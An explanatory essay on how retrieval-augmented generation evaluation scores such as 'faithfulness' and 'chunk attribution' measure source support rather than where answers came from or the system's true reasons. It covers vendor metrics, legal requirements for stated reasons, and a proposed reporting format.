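Some vendors claim that their products measure influence directly. Galileo's *Chunk attribution* describes a score for whether each retrieved passage, or chunk, affected the response. In its example, a user asks about the health benefits of green tea. One chunk mentions antioxidants, another covers black tea, and a third mentions weight loss. The response mentions antioxidants and weight loss, so the first and third chunks count as having affected it.

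This compares content, and a model could have produced the same answer about green tea without reading either chunk. Galileo's scoring model estimates from the texts which tokens in the context affected the response, but it doesn't remove a chunk and rerun the system.

A scoring model trained on the results of such experiments might learn to recognise textual signs of influence. Galileo instead trained its model to agree with its "Plus" metrics. Galileo's *Chunk Attribution Plus* explains that the Plus version prompts a language model to trace the information, which again compares texts. Splunk's *Chunk attribution* has almost the same wording and method.

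Future AGI's *What Is Chunk Attribution?* makes the strongest claim. It says its score shows whether the model used the retrieved chunks or ignored them and answered from memory, which is a causal question. But the evaluator compares the response with the chunks and passes it if the two recognisably match. A model that answered from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and cited a document that agreed, would pass. This error is more serious than the OECD's because a developer might choose this metric to find out where answers came from.

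These scores can still be useful for tuning retrieval. Galileo suggests retrieving fewer chunks if many of them have no effect. Matching content may be enough for this purpose, because a chunk that shares nothing with any response is a reasonable candidate for removal.

A low score is somewhat better evidence about the model's process than a high one. LatticeFlow's *RAG Faithfulness* treats low faithfulness as a sign that the model isn't using its context, and calls claims that are true but unsupported "self-knowledge". The model can't have copied a claim that isn't in the passages, but it could have misread them. In one of LatticeFlow's examples, the model gives ABB's 2023 return on equity as 21.4%, but the figure in the retrieved reference is 28.6%. The model may have remembered the wrong figure or taken another year's figure from the same document.

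### Whether publishing the definition is enough

Vendors can reply that anyone can read the documentation to learn what a score means. AWS publishes its rubrics and judge prompts in full so that people who aren't scientists can understand how it calculates the scores, and it shows a written explanation for each score. This openness is valuable, but a reader who sees an explanation beside the word "faithfulness" might think it gives the RAG system's reasons for its answer, when it actually gives the judge's reasons for the score.

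The reply works best for the developers who set up the metric, because they choose the method, see which claims fail and can use the scores to compare versions of a system. SAS, whose software calculates Ragas metrics, suggests that developers can improve a system using evaluations they don't fully trust, but might not want to use them to make claims about its performance. The score may later appear in an audit or a sales presentation, where the reader is unlikely to have the documentation. Even a definition on the same page doesn't always prevent the mistake, as the OECD entry shows.

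Renaming the score would help, and Microsoft, Databricks and Galileo have shown that it is practical. But a new name won't prevent every misreading. Galileo described an earlier version of *Context Adherence* as measuring whether a response was "purely based on the context provided", which is a claim about where the answer came from. Langfuse, whose definition is otherwise careful, says a score of 1.0 means that every claim "traces back to the context".

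### Mislabelling and harm

Mislabelling is easy to document, but it is hard to show that it has caused harm. No published study seems to have tested how buyers, auditors or users interpret these scores. There also seems to be no documented case of someone making a worse decision because they mistook source support for reasoning faithfulness.

The closest evidence is indirect. *AquiLLM* (2026), a study of a RAG system for scientific research, had participants rate the faithfulness of responses from 1 to 5, with no description of what each number meant. The researchers relied on an understanding the group had developed over about a year of using the system together, and they list the missing descriptions as a limitation. An auditor reading a dashboard for the first time does not have that understanding.

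A customer review hints at what buyers expect. In *Strong model-level AI governance and monitoring*, Sarmiento (2026) writes that IBM's product lets the reviewer's organisation "guarantee" that it meets principles such as explainability. The review doesn't mention the faithfulness score, and the product has other explainability metrics, so this belief may have had nothing to do with the score.

A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle whether the name "faithfulness" changes how auditors interpret the score. Researchers could give auditors otherwise identical reports on a RAG system, with a score of 0.95 labeled "faithfulness" in half of them and "source support" in the other half. They could then ask the auditors whether the system's stated reasons are its real ones, and whether its answers would change if someone edited the documents. If both groups responded the same way, the name would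 matter less than critics think.

### Which decisions need which property

Any harm would come from using the score for a decision that depends on another property. The table gives some examples.

| Question | Property that matters | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Can a nurse confirm this dose in the guideline? | Source support | Compare the answer with the guideline |
| Will the answer change when the hospital updates the guideline? | Provenance | Edit a copy of the guideline and ask again |
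| Is the dose in the guideline safe? | Factuality | Consult other evidence |
| Did a summary leave out an allergy? | Completeness | Look for each important fact in the summary |
| Did a lender refuse a loan for the reasons it gave? | Reasoning faithfulness | Change the stated and unstated factors and run the decision again |

The law sometimes requires reasons to be accurate even if they seem implausible. In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, and its official commentary requires these to describe accurately the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. If a scoring system relied on the age of the applicant's car, the lender must give that as a reason, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness. The lender also can't leave out a principal reason.

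A refusal letter that cites two real missed payments from the applicant's file has full source support, but it still breaks the rule if the main reason for the refusal was the age of the car. Checking source support can catch a false claim of a missed payment, but the lender also needs evidence about how the scoring system reached its decision.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A list of true facts from the file would not be enough, because it wouldn't describe the system's role. It is less clear how much reasoning faithfulness the Article requires, because it doesn't mention a model's internal computation. Under the Act's original timetable, the right applied from August 2026, but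 in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, which could affect when people can use the right in practice.

Voluntary standards are more explicit, and the explanations they describe contain information that a claim ratio does not provide. A 2021 NIST report on explainable AI names "explanation accuracy" as one of four principles, meaning that an explanation must correctly reflect the reason for an output or the system's process. NIST treats this separately from whether the audience can understand the explanation, much as Jacovi and Goldberg separate faithfulness from plausibility. Guidance from Britain's Alan Turing Institute asks for an account of how a model's components turn inputs into outputs. ITI, a trade association for technology companies, described explainability in 2022 as the ability to express the important factors that influenced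 a result.

### What a score of 0.95 leaves open

Suppose a system's answers contain 100 claims, and a perfect checker finds that the passages support 95 of them. Let *a* be the share of claims that are supported and came from the passages, and *m* the share that are supported but came from memory. Then

F = a + m = 0.95

The score gives the sum but not the size of each part. A system that took all 95 supported claims from the passages (m = 0) would score 0.95, and so would one that wrote everything from memory and happened to agree with the passages on 95 claims (m = 0.95). Even with a score of 1.0, m could be anything from 0 to 1.

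*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* includes a run without passages, which scored 0.978 on a metric that counts contradictions instead of support. That run would look just as good on a dashboard.

A developer also can't fill the gap with the rates of answering from memory that Abbas and colleagues found, because they tested fairly small models on passages edited to contradict the original answer.

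### What an accurate report would state

An accurate report would name the property and the method, give the checker's error rates, and include the result of a provenance test or say that nobody has run one. The figures in this example are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property | Source support, the share of claims that the retrieved passages support |
| Score | 0.95, from 2,000 claims |
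| Method | A language model judges each claim; statements such as "I don't know" don't count as claims |
| Checker error | In 1,000 hand-labelled claims from this system, it caught 33 of 40 unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 19 of 960 supported ones |
| Provenance test | After edits to the passages, the system repeated the original value in 20 of 200 cases (10%) |
| Reasoning faithfulness | Not measured |

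Correcting the score for these error rates gives a true unsupported rate of about 3.8%, and so a score of about 0.96.

Galileo already publishes error rates of this kind. It tested its judges on 1,000 responses labeled by human experts. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the metric wrongly flagged about 10% of the responses that kept to their context and missed about 11% of those that didn't. At those rates, even a system that always kept to its context would score about 0.90. A customer whose dashboard showed 0.95 could therefore conclude that the published rates don't apply to their data, and Galileo warns that performance may vary.

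Customers would then need to label some of their own data. Langfuse suggests labelling 20 to 50 answers and comparing the labels with the judge's verdicts. That may be enough to reveal an unclear prompt, but not to estimate how many unsupported claims the judge misses. If each answer has five claims and 5% of all claims are unsupported, 50 answers will contain only about a dozen unsupported claims.

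The provenance test needs a second run with edited passages, but no access to the model's internals. The report should state how much the edits changed each value, because larger changes make a model more likely to answer from memory. It should also state how much of the system's output the test could cover. Abbas and colleagues could test only answers with a number that also appeared in the passages. These made up roughly 70% of answers on their main set of questions, but only 16.5% of long explanations and 21.8% of answers that listed several items. The 10% in the example would apply only to claims of the kind tested.

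If the system also gives reasons for its answers, the last line of the table matters as much as the score. For most current dashboards, the accurate entry would be "Not measured", and an auditor who saw it would know to ask for another test before relying on those reasons.
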